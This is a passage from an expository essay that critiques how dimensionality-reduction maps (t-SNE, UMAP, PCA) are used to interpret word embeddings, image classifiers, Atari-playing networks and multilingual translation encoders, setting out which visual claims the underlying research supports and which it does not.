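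Even a perfect map would show only the neighbours from one training run on one collection of text. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) tested how much these neighbours vary. They trained four kinds of word vector, including skip-gram and GloVe, on each of six collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. They first repeated the training on identical text to measure the randomness of the algorithm, and then with the documents in shuffled order. They also trained on bootstrap samples, each made by drawing as many documents as the collection held, at random and with replacement. Such a sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the documents on average and contains some others more than once.

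Resampling the documents changed the neighbours considerably. In one bootstrap sample of opinions from the 9th Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the skip-gram vectors closest to "pregnancy" were "viability", "pregnancies", "abortion", "abortions" and "fetus". In another they were "abdomen", "tenure", "stepfather", "wife" and "groin". The full lists of ten had no word in common. GloVe vectors for "evolution", trained on a science forum, varied less. "Selection" came first in all seven samples that Antoniak and Mimno print, but "human" and "humans" ranked high in one list and were missing from another.

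The 9th Circuit collection has about 20 million words, a small fraction of what Mikolov and colleagues used. Antoniak and Mimno found more variation in smaller collections and in those with longer documents. Their result counts against using a single list of neighbours, or a map based on it, to describe what the judges of one court associate with pregnancy, but given the difference in size, it is no reason to doubt that vectors trained on billions of words group cities with cities. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosine similarities over many bootstrap samples.

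### The cone that t-SNE cannot show

Mimno and Thompson found that skip-gram word vectors point in roughly the same direction, within what they call a narrow cone. They averaged the vectors of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and took the inner product of each vector with this mean. All of the products were large and positive. The context vectors point the opposite way. A t-SNE map can give the impression that the word vectors point in all directions from the origin, because the words usually fill a roughly round area, with topics spread out in all directions.

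The cause is negative sampling. Early in training, all inner products are near zero, so σ is close to 0.5 for real and random pairs alike. With five random words for each real one, the pushes in the update formula have five times the total weight of the pull. These pushes drive the word vectors and the context vectors into separate regions. Mimno and Thompson varied the number of random words from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each value. The inner products with the mean grew with the number of random words, and the starting point made no visible difference. GloVe vectors, which are trained without negative sampling, did not form such a cone.

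A t-SNE map drawn from Euclidean distances cannot reveal a cone of this kind. Write each word vector as a shared offset m plus an individual part u. The offset cancels in the difference between any two words:

(u₁ + m) − (u₂ + m) = u₁ − u₂

All pairwise distances are the same with and without m, so t-SNE computes the same similarities and can produce the same map. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular and 1.41 apart. Adding (0, 0, 3) to both leaves them 1.41 apart but raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.9.

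Using cosine distance for the map would not help much. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.1, and it shrinks by the same factor of ten for every pair of length-1 vectors perpendicular to the offset. t-SNE and UMAP both adjust their widths to the scale of the data, so a uniform shrinkage has no effect on the map. (Real word vectors differ in length, so for them this is only approximately true.)

PCA has a similar limitation, because it normally subtracts the mean before finding axes. It can show the separation between word vectors and context vectors if both sets are mapped together, because the gap between them adds to the variance. Mimno and Thompson show PCA and t-SNE maps of the two sets side by side, and observe that the t-SNE layout is more readable but hides their divergence. The cone is easiest to find without a map, by computing each vector's inner product with the mean.

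The cone affects how to interpret cosine similarity, because a shared offset raises the similarity even of unrelated words. It has much less effect on the order of neighbours. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean from all the vectors, the correlation with human ratings went from 0.28 to 0.27 on SimLex and from 0.56 to 0.58 on MEN.

### Analogies as parallel arrows

The best-known property of word vectors is that adding and subtracting them solves some analogies, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) gives another example, in which "France" minus "Paris" is similar to "Italy" minus "Rome". The arrow from "Paris" to "France" is nearly parallel to the arrow from "Rome" to "Italy" and about as long, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. Researchers have since looked for such parallelograms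 among the features of sparse autoencoders.

t-SNE does not preserve such arrows. Suppose a map places "man" and "woman" 1 unit apart and "king" and "queen" 1 unit apart, with 20 units between the pairs and both arrows pointing up. Turning the second arrow on its side changes the distances between the pairs by about half a unit in 20. The cost depends mainly on close neighbours, so it hardly changes, and the other words around "king" and "queen" decide which way the arrow points. Arrows that are not parallel on a t-SNE map are therefore no evidence against an analogy.

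A linear projection such as PCA keeps equal arrows equal, because the projection of a difference is the difference of the projections. But arrows that are equal in the projection can differ in the original space. For example, if the projection drops the third coordinate, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) both become (1, 0), although the angle between them is 143 degrees.

Liu, Bremer and colleagues found a milder case of this in a standard collection of 14 kinds of analogy. On a PCA map, the arrows from countries to nationalities looked more parallel than almost any others. In the original 300 dimensions, most pairs of these arrows had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, or angles of about 45 to 60 degrees. Random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the arrows do point in a similar direction, but they are much less parallel than they looked on the map.

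PCA can also hide an analogy. For singular and plural nouns, its axes separated animals from fruits, because that difference accounts for more of the variance than grammatical number does. When Liu, Bremer and colleagues instead fitted a linear classifier to separate singulars from plurals and used its direction as the horizontal axis, the arrows lined up. On a similar axis from male to female words, the most extreme of the 10,000 most frequent words were male and female names and stereotypically gendered jobs.

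An axis chosen this way could produce parallel arrows by chance, because there are only about 30 word pairs in 300 dimensions. Liu, Bremer and colleagues applied the same procedure to many sets of random word pairs and measured how well those arrows lined up. The arrows for singular and plural nouns lined up far better than those for random pairs. Countries and capitals gave a stronger result than adjectives and their opposites, and several other optimised projections were no better than chance.

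### Words that change their meaning

Hamilton and colleagues used t-SNE to show how word meanings change over time. They trained separate vectors for each decade of books since 1800. The axes of each training run are arbitrary, so they rotated each decade's vectors to match the next decade's as closely as possible. Their maps show "gay" moving from "cheerful" to homosexuality, "broadcast" from sowing seeds to radio and television, and "awful" from "full of awe" to "terrible".

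To map a word's history, Hamilton and colleagues collected its nearest neighbours from all the periods and ran t-SNE on the modern vectors. They then held the other words fixed in their modern positions and added the target word's older vectors, starting each one at the centre of its neighbours from that period. They point out that all the words are really moving. The map shows which words the target was near, but the length and shape of its path are not measurements.

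The claim that these words changed does not depend on the map. Hamilton and colleagues took 28 historical shifts documented in dictionaries and earlier studies, such as "gay" moving toward "lesbian" and away from "happy". They tested whether the cosine similarity of each pair rose or fell over the decades as expected. With skip-gram vectors from the full English collection, every pair moved in the expected direction, and the trend was statistically significant for 89 per cent. Searching for unknown shifts was less reliable. Of the ten words that moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s, they judged seven to be genuine changes. "Romance" was on the list because the scanned novels sometimes included advertisements.

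They also used the distance each word moved between decades to propose two general laws, that frequent words change more slowly and that words with many meanings change faster. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested both laws on text in which no change was possible. They shuffled short passages of twentieth-century English fiction across the decades, so that every "decade" contained the same mixture. If the laws described real change, the pattern should have disappeared or become much weaker.

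| Measure | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between frequency and apparent change | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| Variance in change explained by frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Variance explained by frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |

Most of the effect remained after the shuffling, so changes in meaning cannot explain most of it. It comes from sampling noise, because two samples of text never give a word exactly the same vector. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that, for vectors of length 1, the expected cosine distance between a word's vectors from two such samples equals the total variance of the coordinates. A rare word has fewer occurrences to average over, so its vector is noisier and appears to move further. Once they had accounted for frequency, a word's number of meanings explained little more.

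The test leaves the matter partly open. Dubossarsky and colleagues ran it on compressed association scores, which measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Hamilton and colleagues had based their laws on skip-gram vectors, partly to avoid this kind of noise, and had started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors, which they believed would solve the problem. Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for skip-gram in a related control that used repeated samples from the single year 1999, but their shuffled test does not reproduce the original procedure exactly. When they left the association scores uncompressed, frequency explained 8 per cent of the variance in the real decades and none in the shuffled ones, so there may be a small real effect. A survey of the field, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), treats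 the existence of such laws as an open question.

Word frequency, not t-SNE, caused this failure. The two laws are based on cosine distances in the original space, so even a map without distortion would show the same false movement. In *Semantic change at large*, Dubossarsky (2018) notes that most studies of changing meaning used cosine distance, although nobody had tested whether it measures change accurately. The maps of "gay", "broadcast" and "awful" also have no shuffled counterpart to show how far each word appears to move when its meaning stays the same.

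## Hidden layers of image classifiers and game-playing networks

A map of an image classifier's hidden layer usually has one point per image. Researchers colour the points by class, see a separate cluster for each colour, and conclude that the layer has learned the classes. Draganov and Dohn list 45 papers that map learned representations with t-SNE or UMAP to verify that a network extracts the right features.

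The argument is that the classes lie apart in the original space and that training moved them apart. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP uses the class labels, so clusters of a single colour do show that images of the same class tend to be neighbours in that space. But the gaps between clusters depend partly on the algorithm, and one map of a trained network can't show what the layer looked like before training.

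### Early maps, and the classifiers behind them

Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, made some of the early maps of this kind. They trained a network to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and wanted to know whether its hidden layers would be useful for other tasks. They coloured their t-SNE maps by broader groups that were not among the training labels, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, because they expected layers near the output to separate the 1,000 classes anyway. The broader groups were separated in a late layer, but not in an early one or in two older, hand-designed ways of describing images. The late layer also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, another photograph collection. Andrej Karpathy made his popular maps of "CNN codes" in a similar way, but showed the photographs themselves in place of dots.

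One map by Donahue and colleagues showed office objects photographed with a webcam and with a better camera. In the late layer, scissors from both cameras lay together, whereas SURF, an older image description, scattered some of them among chairs and mugs. They also tested the vectors without a map, by training a classifier on pictures from the better camera and testing it on webcam pictures. It was right 91 per cent of the time with the late layer and 39 per cent with SURF. When they trained it on product photographs from Amazon instead, the figures were 52 and 11 per cent, so the layer had not removed every difference between sources of images. On SUN-397, a classifier using the network's late layers chose the right one of 397 scene types about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method.

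They report in a footnote that the same network with random weights performed about as well as traditional hand-designed image descriptions. So even an untrained network, the control described earlier, can produce useful vectors.

### Layers before and after training

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues ran this control in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017). They used three collections of small images, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For each map they took 2,000 images and calculated the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belong to its class, averaged over all points. With ten equally common classes, chance would give 10 per cent.

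| Images and vectors mapped | Neighbourhood hit on the map | Test accuracy of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | 89.1% | – |
| MNIST, last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% | – |
| MNIST, last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer, untrained | 20.9% | – |
| SVHN, first hidden layer, trained | 52.8% | 77.4% |
| SVHN, last hidden layer, trained | 67.0% | 77.4% |
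| SVHN, last hidden layer, trained convolutional network | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, last hidden layer, trained convolutional network | 53.4% | 79.2% |

Rauber and colleagues had expected the untrained MNIST network to separate the digits far worse than the raw pixels do, but it did almost as well. Ten fairly clear islands on a map of MNIST are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything, since they also appear with random weights. On the house numbers, however, the untrained network was not far above chance, so training must have produced most of the separation.

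The neighbourhood hit comes from the map, so it cannot reveal errors made by the projection. Test accuracy can help here, because the output layer of these networks is a linear classifier that works directly on the last hidden layer. The accuracy shows how well flat boundaries in the original space separate the classes on new images. For CIFAR-10 it is 79 per cent, although barely half of a point's neighbours on the map share its class. Classes that overlap on the map are thus largely separable in the layer's 512 dimensions. (The overlap may not be t-SNE's fault, since a boundary can separate two classes even where many nearest neighbours lie on the wrong side of it. Computing the neighbourhood hit in the original space would settle this.)

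A map of class islands in the last hidden layer therefore adds little to the accuracy figure. Maps are more useful for finding groups that nobody has labelled. On the SVHN maps, each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues checked the images and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They reasoned that this difference was irrelevant to the task and might be making it harder, so they converted the images to outlines, which look the same for dark and light digits, and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points for the plain network and by 0.65 points for the convolutional one, and the paired clusters disappeared from the new maps.

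The experiment confirmed a prediction based on the map. It did not measure how far apart the dark and light digits were in the original space, but the practical conclusion does not depend on that distance.

Other readings of these maps go further than the evidence. A web page on the same research at Utrecht University describes a map that follows MNIST images through training. The points start in an unstructured centre and spread out into separate classes. The researchers conclude that training worked well except for the digit 4, which they say needs more examples. Counting the network's errors on each digit would be a more direct check.

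### A bad network that looks like a good one

Draganov and Dohn ran a small test of the usual argument that islands show a network has learned its classes. If the argument holds, people should be able to pick out a worse network from its map. They trained VGG11, a standard image classifier, on MNIST with a low learning rate, so that it improved slowly. They drew t-SNE and UMAP maps of its last convolutional layer during training and printed them in four columns. In three columns the network's accuracy was above 90 per cent, and in the other it was about 70 per cent. They asked colleagues in their department to find the low-accuracy column, and about half of the answers were right.

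This was an informal test with one network and one easy dataset, and Draganov and Dohn do not say how many colleagues took part. Guessing among four columns would be right a quarter of the time, so the colleagues may have seen a real difference. If there were ten of them, five or more would be right by luck about 8 per cent of the time; with twenty, ten or more would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Even so, if the maps reliably show what a network has learned, a drop of more than 20 percentage points in accuracy should be obvious.

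The projections may have shown the layer accurately. The last convolutional layer may already have separated the digits well, with the errors arising in the three layers that normally follow it in VGG11. Rauber and colleagues' untrained network shows that a layer needs to learn very little to separate the digits in MNIST. Fitting a linear classifier to the mapped vectors at each of the four stages would test this explanation. If the classifier did equally well at all four, the maps represented the layer correctly, and the mistake was to judge the whole network by them. Whatever the result, clear islands did not guarantee an accurate network.

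### Images that belong to no island

Class maps can also hide doubtful cases. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that when a point moves steadily from one cluster to another in the original space, its position on the map can jump. In their example with two overlapping clouds, a new point landed with one cluster when it was 47 per cent of the way between the centres and with the other at 48 per cent.

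The jump happens because t-SNE uses a heavy-tailed curve on the plane. Suppose two equally large clusters lie at −10 and 10 on the map, and a new point is equally similar to both. In t-SNE, the pull from a neighbour at map distance r is proportional to r/(1 + r²), which shrinks as r grows beyond 1. If the new point sits at 1, the nearer cluster pulls with 9/82, or 0.110, and the farther one with 11/122, or 0.090. The point drifts toward the nearer cluster, and the imbalance grows as it moves. Repulsion hardly matters when the clusters are this far away. SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, uses a bell curve on the plane, which makes the pull proportional to r. The farther cluster would then pull harder, by 11 to 9, and bring the point back to the middle.

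Liu and colleagues proved the general version for two large, equal and widely separated groups. Near the midpoint, the force on the new point is approximately

(y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖²

The clusters lie at θ and −θ. The point's position has a component y∥ along the line between them and a component y⊥ at right angles to it, and ε measures how much more similar the point is to the cluster at θ. The first term pushes the point away from the middle, and the second pulls it onto the line. A tiny change in ε can therefore determine which cluster the point joins. The heavy tail that makes room between clusters in t-SNE also makes that space unstable for an image that belongs there.

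This matters most for images unlike those in the training data. Liu and colleagues mapped a CIFAR-10 classifier's 512-dimensional vectors for 2,000 test images from that dataset and 1,000 close-up photographs of textures. Some of the textures appeared inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. Without labels, a reader would take them for ordinary members of those classes. In the original space, however, their vectors resembled both the CIFAR-10 images and the other textures, so their apparently clear membership in those classes is an artifact of the projection.

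Liu and colleagues used their score for how easily a point moves on the map to look for the misplaced textures. In the three clusters they examined, a texture scored higher than a genuine member about 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance and about 70 per cent for kernel PCA, a standard detection method. The scores also correlated with the classifier's uncertainty about each image, at 0.49 to 0.64, so the network often showed signs of uncertainty that the map removed. The score would still miss many misplaced images, and computing it exactly took 35 seconds per point on a laptop.

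### A radio receiver with no clusters

With image classifiers, a reader knows in advance how many clusters to expect. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied a network without obvious classes, which estimates the transmitted bits from a raw radio signal. They wanted to know whether its layers sort signals into distinct types.

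They searched for clusters before looking at a map. For each signal, they summarised the distribution of activation values in each channel of a layer, then ran HDBSCAN on the summaries. This algorithm groups points in dense regions and can leave others unassigned. When they adjusted it to leave out as few signals as possible, nearly all of them fell into one large cluster, and the standard measures of cluster quality were close to zero.

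UMAP maps of the same summaries showed the signals along a continuous path ordered by signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the signal relative to the background noise), again with no clear clusters. A simpler summary produced one path, and a more detailed one produced two that merged where noise was high. A gradual ordering by noise is plausible because conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise. Using a different method, the team also found that noise was the dominant influence and that the receiver's speed had little effect. Both the map and the failed search for clusters therefore support a continuous arrangement, but the number of paths depends on how the researchers summarised the activations.

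When Tuononen and colleagues used UMAP as a step before clustering, the results became erratic. There were usually more clusters but also more unassigned signals, although a few settings assigned almost every signal to a cluster. The contrast was greatest for raw activations, where HDBSCAN left every signal unassigned in the original space but sometimes assigned all of them after UMAP. Such clusters might be real groups that are hard to detect in high dimensions, or UMAP might have created them by giving every point a close neighbour. Because the results varied across layers and settings, the researchers used UMAP only for pictures.

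Their clustering of ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, is a useful comparison with the island maps. With the settings that earlier work recommended, HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, left 73 to 95 per cent of the images outside any cluster. Other settings reduced that share, so the result does not rule out clusters, but finding them took more than the usual settings.

As a test, they checked whether signals from a type of radio channel that the network had not been trained on fell inside the clusters in the original space. With the simpler summary, 15.6 per cent of these signals fell inside, and with the more detailed one, only two signals did. But the more detailed summary also reduced the share of familiar test signals inside the clusters from 91.8 to 79.0 per cent.

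### What an Atari-playing network groups together

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to play video games from the screen. For each possible action, it estimates the total reward that will follow, giving less weight to later rewards. Mnih and colleagues published the best-known version in 2015, with a t-SNE map of its last hidden layer during play. Each point was a moment in Space Invaders, coloured by the reward the network predicted. They noted that some moments lay close together because their predicted rewards were similar, even though their screens looked different. These were selected examples, but the map suggested that the network had learned more than what the screen looks like.

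Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) took the idea much further in *Graying the black box*. They recorded 120,000 moments of play from DQNs trained on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, reduced the 512 activation values to 50 with PCA, and ran t-SNE. They coloured the points using facts extracted from the screen, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left. By clicking through the points and following the order of play, they put together an account of each network's strategy.

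In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side and send the ball above the wall. Zahavy and colleagues found one group of clusters in which the network was digging the tunnel. Play stayed in that group until the tunnel was finished, then moved to another where the ball was often above the bricks. In Seaquest, where a submarine must rescue divers and surface for air, the clusters differed in oxygen level and in whether the submarine carried a diver. In Pacman, they differed in how many bricks were left to collect.

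The game records support the behavioural part of this account without any map. The submarine never went to the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers, and the Pacman player collected the bonus bricks at very regular times. The larger claim by Zahavy and colleagues is that the network groups game states in a hierarchy, and that this explains its success.

Zahavy and colleagues make that claim without the control that Rauber and colleagues ran on image classifiers. Successive screens of a game are almost identical, and screens with the same bricks missing look alike, so a map of raw pixels might show many of the same trails and clusters. The first moments of a game formed their own zones, but the DQN's input for those moments includes blank frames, which could be enough to separate them. A separate Breakout cluster contained moments when a bug let the ball through an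 unfinished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues see this cluster as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not only its pixels. Mapping the raw screens and the activations of an untrained network would test that interpretation, but they show neither map.

They did test whether the clusters were useful for describing play. They formed the clusters from the two t-SNE coordinates and the network's predicted reward, favouring groupings that kept successive moments together. They then built a simplified model of each game in which every cluster is one state, and estimated from the records how often play moves between clusters, how long this takes and how much reward it brings. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better than the chosen one. This is a weak test, because almost any grouping of similar screens would describe a game better than a random one. The rewards calculated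 from the model also closely matched the DQN's predictions, although this partly reflects how accurate those predictions were.

Zahavy and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on new games. They built the model from 100 recorded games and estimated how the network moved between clusters in the highest-scoring games and, separately, in the lowest-scoring ones. They then followed 60 other games and "ejected" the network once its movements looked more like those of the low-scoring games. Games without an ejection beat the average score of all 60 by 36 per cent in Breakout, 20 per cent in Seaquest and 4.7 per cent in Pacman. The clusters therefore carry information about how a game will end. But they were drawn on the t-SNE map, so this result does not show that the 512-dimensional vectors form the same groups. Zahavy and colleagues also tried clustering the activations without t-SNE, but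 they give no figures for the comparison and say that they kept t-SNE because it was fast and gave nice results.

Maps of this kind became common in research on game-playing networks. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) points out that each map is also limited to the hidden layer of one network, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to several. The paper's software therefore also maps the contents of the game console's memory, which mean the same thing whichever network is playing. Readers can use this second map to compare where different networks go in a game, but it contains no information about their hidden layers.

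## The claim of a shared language inside Google's translation system

A neural translation system has two parts. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and the decoder produces the translation one piece at a time. Most early systems handled a single pair of languages. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained one encoder and one decoder on several pairs at once. They only had to add a marker at the start of each input that names the target language.

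One of Google's models learned to translate from Portuguese into English and from English into Spanish. It could then also translate from Portuguese into Spanish without having seen an example of that pair, which is called zero-shot translation. On BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one, the model scored 21.6. A model that had also learned the two reverse directions scored 24.8, while translating through English scored 30.9. Zero-shot translation from Spanish into Japanese, a less related pair, scored 9.1, about half the score for going through English.

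Zero-shot translation would be easy to explain if the encoder produced an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is the same for every language. The decoder could then write Spanish from a Portuguese sentence as easily as from an English one. Johnson and colleagues suspected something like this because training on the reverse directions had helped, even though those directions added only Spanish input and Portuguese output, which Portuguese-to-Spanish translation doesn't use.

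### The map of 444 translations

To look for an interlingua, they mapped the model's context vectors. At each step t, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors:

c(t) = Σᵢ α(t,i) hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the encoder's vector for piece i of the source sentence, and the attention weights α(t,i) are positive and add up to 1. When the decoder is about to write "casa" in a translation of "the red house", most of the weight should fall on "house". The result c(t) is the context vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. (It has nothing to do with the context vectors of word2vec.)

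The model behind the main map had learned to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. Johnson and colleagues collected 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in the three languages and had the model translate each sentence into the other two languages. This gave 444 translations and 9,978 context vectors, about 22 per translation. They used t-SNE to map the vectors in three dimensions, joined the points of each translation with a line, and gave each triple its own colour.

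The map showed clear clusters of a single colour, each generally containing translations of one sentence between different languages. A close-up of the cluster for a sentence about the height of the stratosphere showed all three source languages together. The map also included translations between Japanese and Korean, which were zero-shot for this model.

### How much of the closeness is built in

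Each triple produces six translations, which form 15 pairs. Three of these pairs have the same source sentence and differ only in the target language. In those pairs, the encoder receives the same words apart from the marker, so its vectors should be similar whether or not there is an interlingua. If only these pairs were close, the map would show 222 small clusters, one for each source sentence, instead of 74 larger ones. The evidence for an interlingua comes from the other 12 pairs, where the source languages differ.

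A shared target language can't create this mixing alone. Each context vector is an average of encoder vectors, and the decoder controls only the attention weights. Because those weights are positive, the average lies among the encoder vectors. If the Japanese and Korean encoder vectors occupied separate regions, the context vectors would stay in those regions. Mixed clusters are therefore evidence about the encoder, provided the map is faithful.

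But the maps show less than the word "interlingua" suggests. t-SNE tends to sharpen clusters, so translations of the stratosphere sentence would cluster even if their Japanese and Korean vectors were far from identical, as long as they were somewhat closer to one another than to the 73 sentences on other subjects. The stratosphere sentence also contains "10km" and "50km", and Johnson and colleagues mention that Japanese and Korean text share many word pieces, such as numbers, names and punctuation. A map from an untrained network would have shown how much of the clustering comes from such pieces, but they do not present one.

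### A model with a separate region

Johnson and colleagues also publish a map that counts against the claim. It shows 459 translations of 153 triples from the model trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. Many of the zero-shot translations from Portuguese into Spanish formed a large separate region, while others lay near the translations in the two trained directions. Those in the separate region tended to have lower BLEU scores.

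They followed this up in the original 1,024 dimensions. To compare translations of different lengths, they treated each one as a path through its context vectors and measured the average distance between two paths at matching fractions of their length. For example, they would compare a translation of three pieces with one of five at the start, at each quarter of the way, and at the end, interpolating the shorter path's missing points. For each zero-shot translation, they measured the distance to a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction. The correlation between this distance and the BLEU score was −0.42.

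The correlation of −0.42 was calculated without t-SNE, so the link between distance and quality is not a projection artifact. The link is moderate, accounting for about 18 per cent of the variance in the scores. It does not show that distance causes poor translations, because a long or unusual sentence could lead to both a large distance and a poor translation. It also does not establish whether the separate region exists in the original space, which would require comparing distances within and between the groups.

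In the paper's abstract, Johnson and colleagues write that their analysis "hints at a universal interlingua representation", but in the conclusion they write more confidently that the models "learn a form of interlingua representation between all involved language pairs". Their Portuguese–Spanish map contradicts the word "all". Later summaries differ depending on which map they rely on. *A Brief Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites the paper for the finding that context vectors of unseen language pairs differ from those of trained ones. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) cites it for the finding that sentences with the same meaning generally cluster, and adds that nobody had measured how much they do so for each language.

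### Measuring the overlap without a map

In *An Empirical Analysis of NMT-Derived Interlingual Embeddings* (2017), España-Bonet, Varga and colleagues tried to go beyond pictures. They trained a similar system on Arabic, English and Spanish, summed the encoder's vectors for each sentence, and computed cosine similarities between the sums.

| Sentences compared | After 4 million training sentences | After 112 million |
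|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish, same meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Arabic and English, same meaning | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Two unrelated English sentences | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Two unrelated Arabic sentences | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Early in training, language mattered more than meaning, but later meaning mattered more. This is good evidence for the modest reading of Google's map and shows that the grouping by meaning came from training. España-Bonet and colleagues also encoded the same sentence for two different target languages and found a similarity of 0.91 to 0.98. This built-in closeness was much greater than the closeness between true translations, which had a similarity of 0.59 to 0.71, so the encoder's output still depends a good deal on the source language.

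Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023), in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*, made the comparison most directly relevant to the 2016 claim. They kept the English output the same, changed only the source language, and compared the context vectors step by step. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 for French and Portuguese and 0.78 for Greek and French, but Tamil had low similarity to the languages with plenty of training data. An offset shared by all vectors, like the cone in skip-gram, would raise all these values, so the differences between languages are more informative than how high the values are.

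Those differences also affected how much each language gained from training on many languages at once. The BLEU score rose by 20.1 points for Bosnian, which was similar to well-resourced languages, and by only 3.6 for Tamil. The gains had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a score that combines the similarities with how well each language translates on its own. Stap and colleagues point out that although identical context vectors guarantee identical translations, different vectors can also produce the same translation. A system can therefore translate well without an interlingua.

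### Comparing 103 languages with SVCCA

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, studied a Google translation system for 103 languages. They used singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares two sets of vectors for the same items. The items were nearly 3,000 sentences, each in every language, and they represented each sentence by averaging a layer's vectors over the sentence's positions.

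The method first reduces each language's vectors to the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance. It then finds the weighted sum of the French coordinates and the weighted sum of the English coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other across the sentences. It repeats this for further weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, then averages all the correlations to get the score.

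Because SVCCA allows any weighted sums, it tests a weaker kind of sharing than t-SNE does. If every French vector equaled its English counterpart plus the same large offset, the SVCCA score would be a perfect 1, but a t-SNE map would show two separate clusters. Even unrelated vectors also score above zero. With 3,000 sentences and 500 directions for each language, the squared correlations between two sets of random vectors would average about 0.17, so it is safer to compare scores with one another than with zero.

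Kudugunta and colleagues found that languages group by family. They drew their maps with Laplacian eigenmaps, not t-SNE, and each point was a whole language. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even in the lowest layer, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman script. When the target was English, the representations of the source languages became more similar toward the top of the encoder but remained "far from perfectly aligned". When the source was English, the encoder's representations of its sentences diverged depending on the target language. Both results conflict with a strict interlingua, in which a sentence's representation would depend only on its meaning and not on the source or target language.

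### Building the shared representation on purpose

Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, tried to force a system to have an interlingua by giving each language its own encoder and decoder and putting a shared layer between them. This layer turns any sentence into 50 vectors and receives no marker for the source or target language.

The shared layer alone was not enough for zero-shot translation, which scored below 1 BLEU between French and Russian in Lu and colleagues' first version. Every training pair had English on one side, so the model learned to translate from English and into English as two separate tasks, and no decoder had to handle both English and, say, French input. Lu and colleagues then added training in which the model reproduced sentences in the same language. The French decoder now received both English and French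 sentences through the shared layer, and zero-shot translation began to work.

They also used the shared vectors to train a classifier to tell positive from negative English restaurant and business reviews, and applied it unchanged to other languages. It classified 89.2 per cent of German reviews and 91.1 per cent of French ones correctly. Always answering "positive" would have done almost as well, because 86.7 per cent of the German reviews and 88.5 per cent of the French ones were positive.

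Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, kept Google's single encoder and looked at why its zero-shot translations were poor. Their model had learned to translate between English and German and between English and French. When it was asked to translate German into French, 60 per cent of the output was in French, 25 per cent was in German and 14 per cent was in English. For sentences in the right language, the model scored only 0.5 BLEU points below translation through English in one direction and 2.7 below in the other. A low zero-shot score can come from choosing the wrong language, even if the encoder has captured the meaning. This could also account for part of the −0.42 correlation.

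Arivazhagan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between context vectors for 100 sentences in the three languages and found that it fell during training, then levelled off. They then added a penalty on the cosine distance between the encodings of an English sentence and its translation. The context vectors moved closer together, and zero-shot translation improved to about the level of translating through English, without any loss in the trained directions.

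| Direction | Single shared model | With the researchers' change | Through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to French (Arivazhagan and colleagues) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| French to German (Arivazhagan and colleagues) | 11.8 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| French to Russian (Lu and colleagues) | 8.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| Russian to French (Lu and colleagues) | 9.8 | 21.6 | 27.3 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the alignment and the translations improved. It also suggests that ordinary training had left the alignment incomplete. However, the penalty also fixed the wrong-language problem, so shared meaning does not explain the whole gain. The result varied with the data. In a smaller test with five languages and the same English sentences in every pair, the unmodified model was already within about 1 point of translation through English.

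### Shared features in large language models

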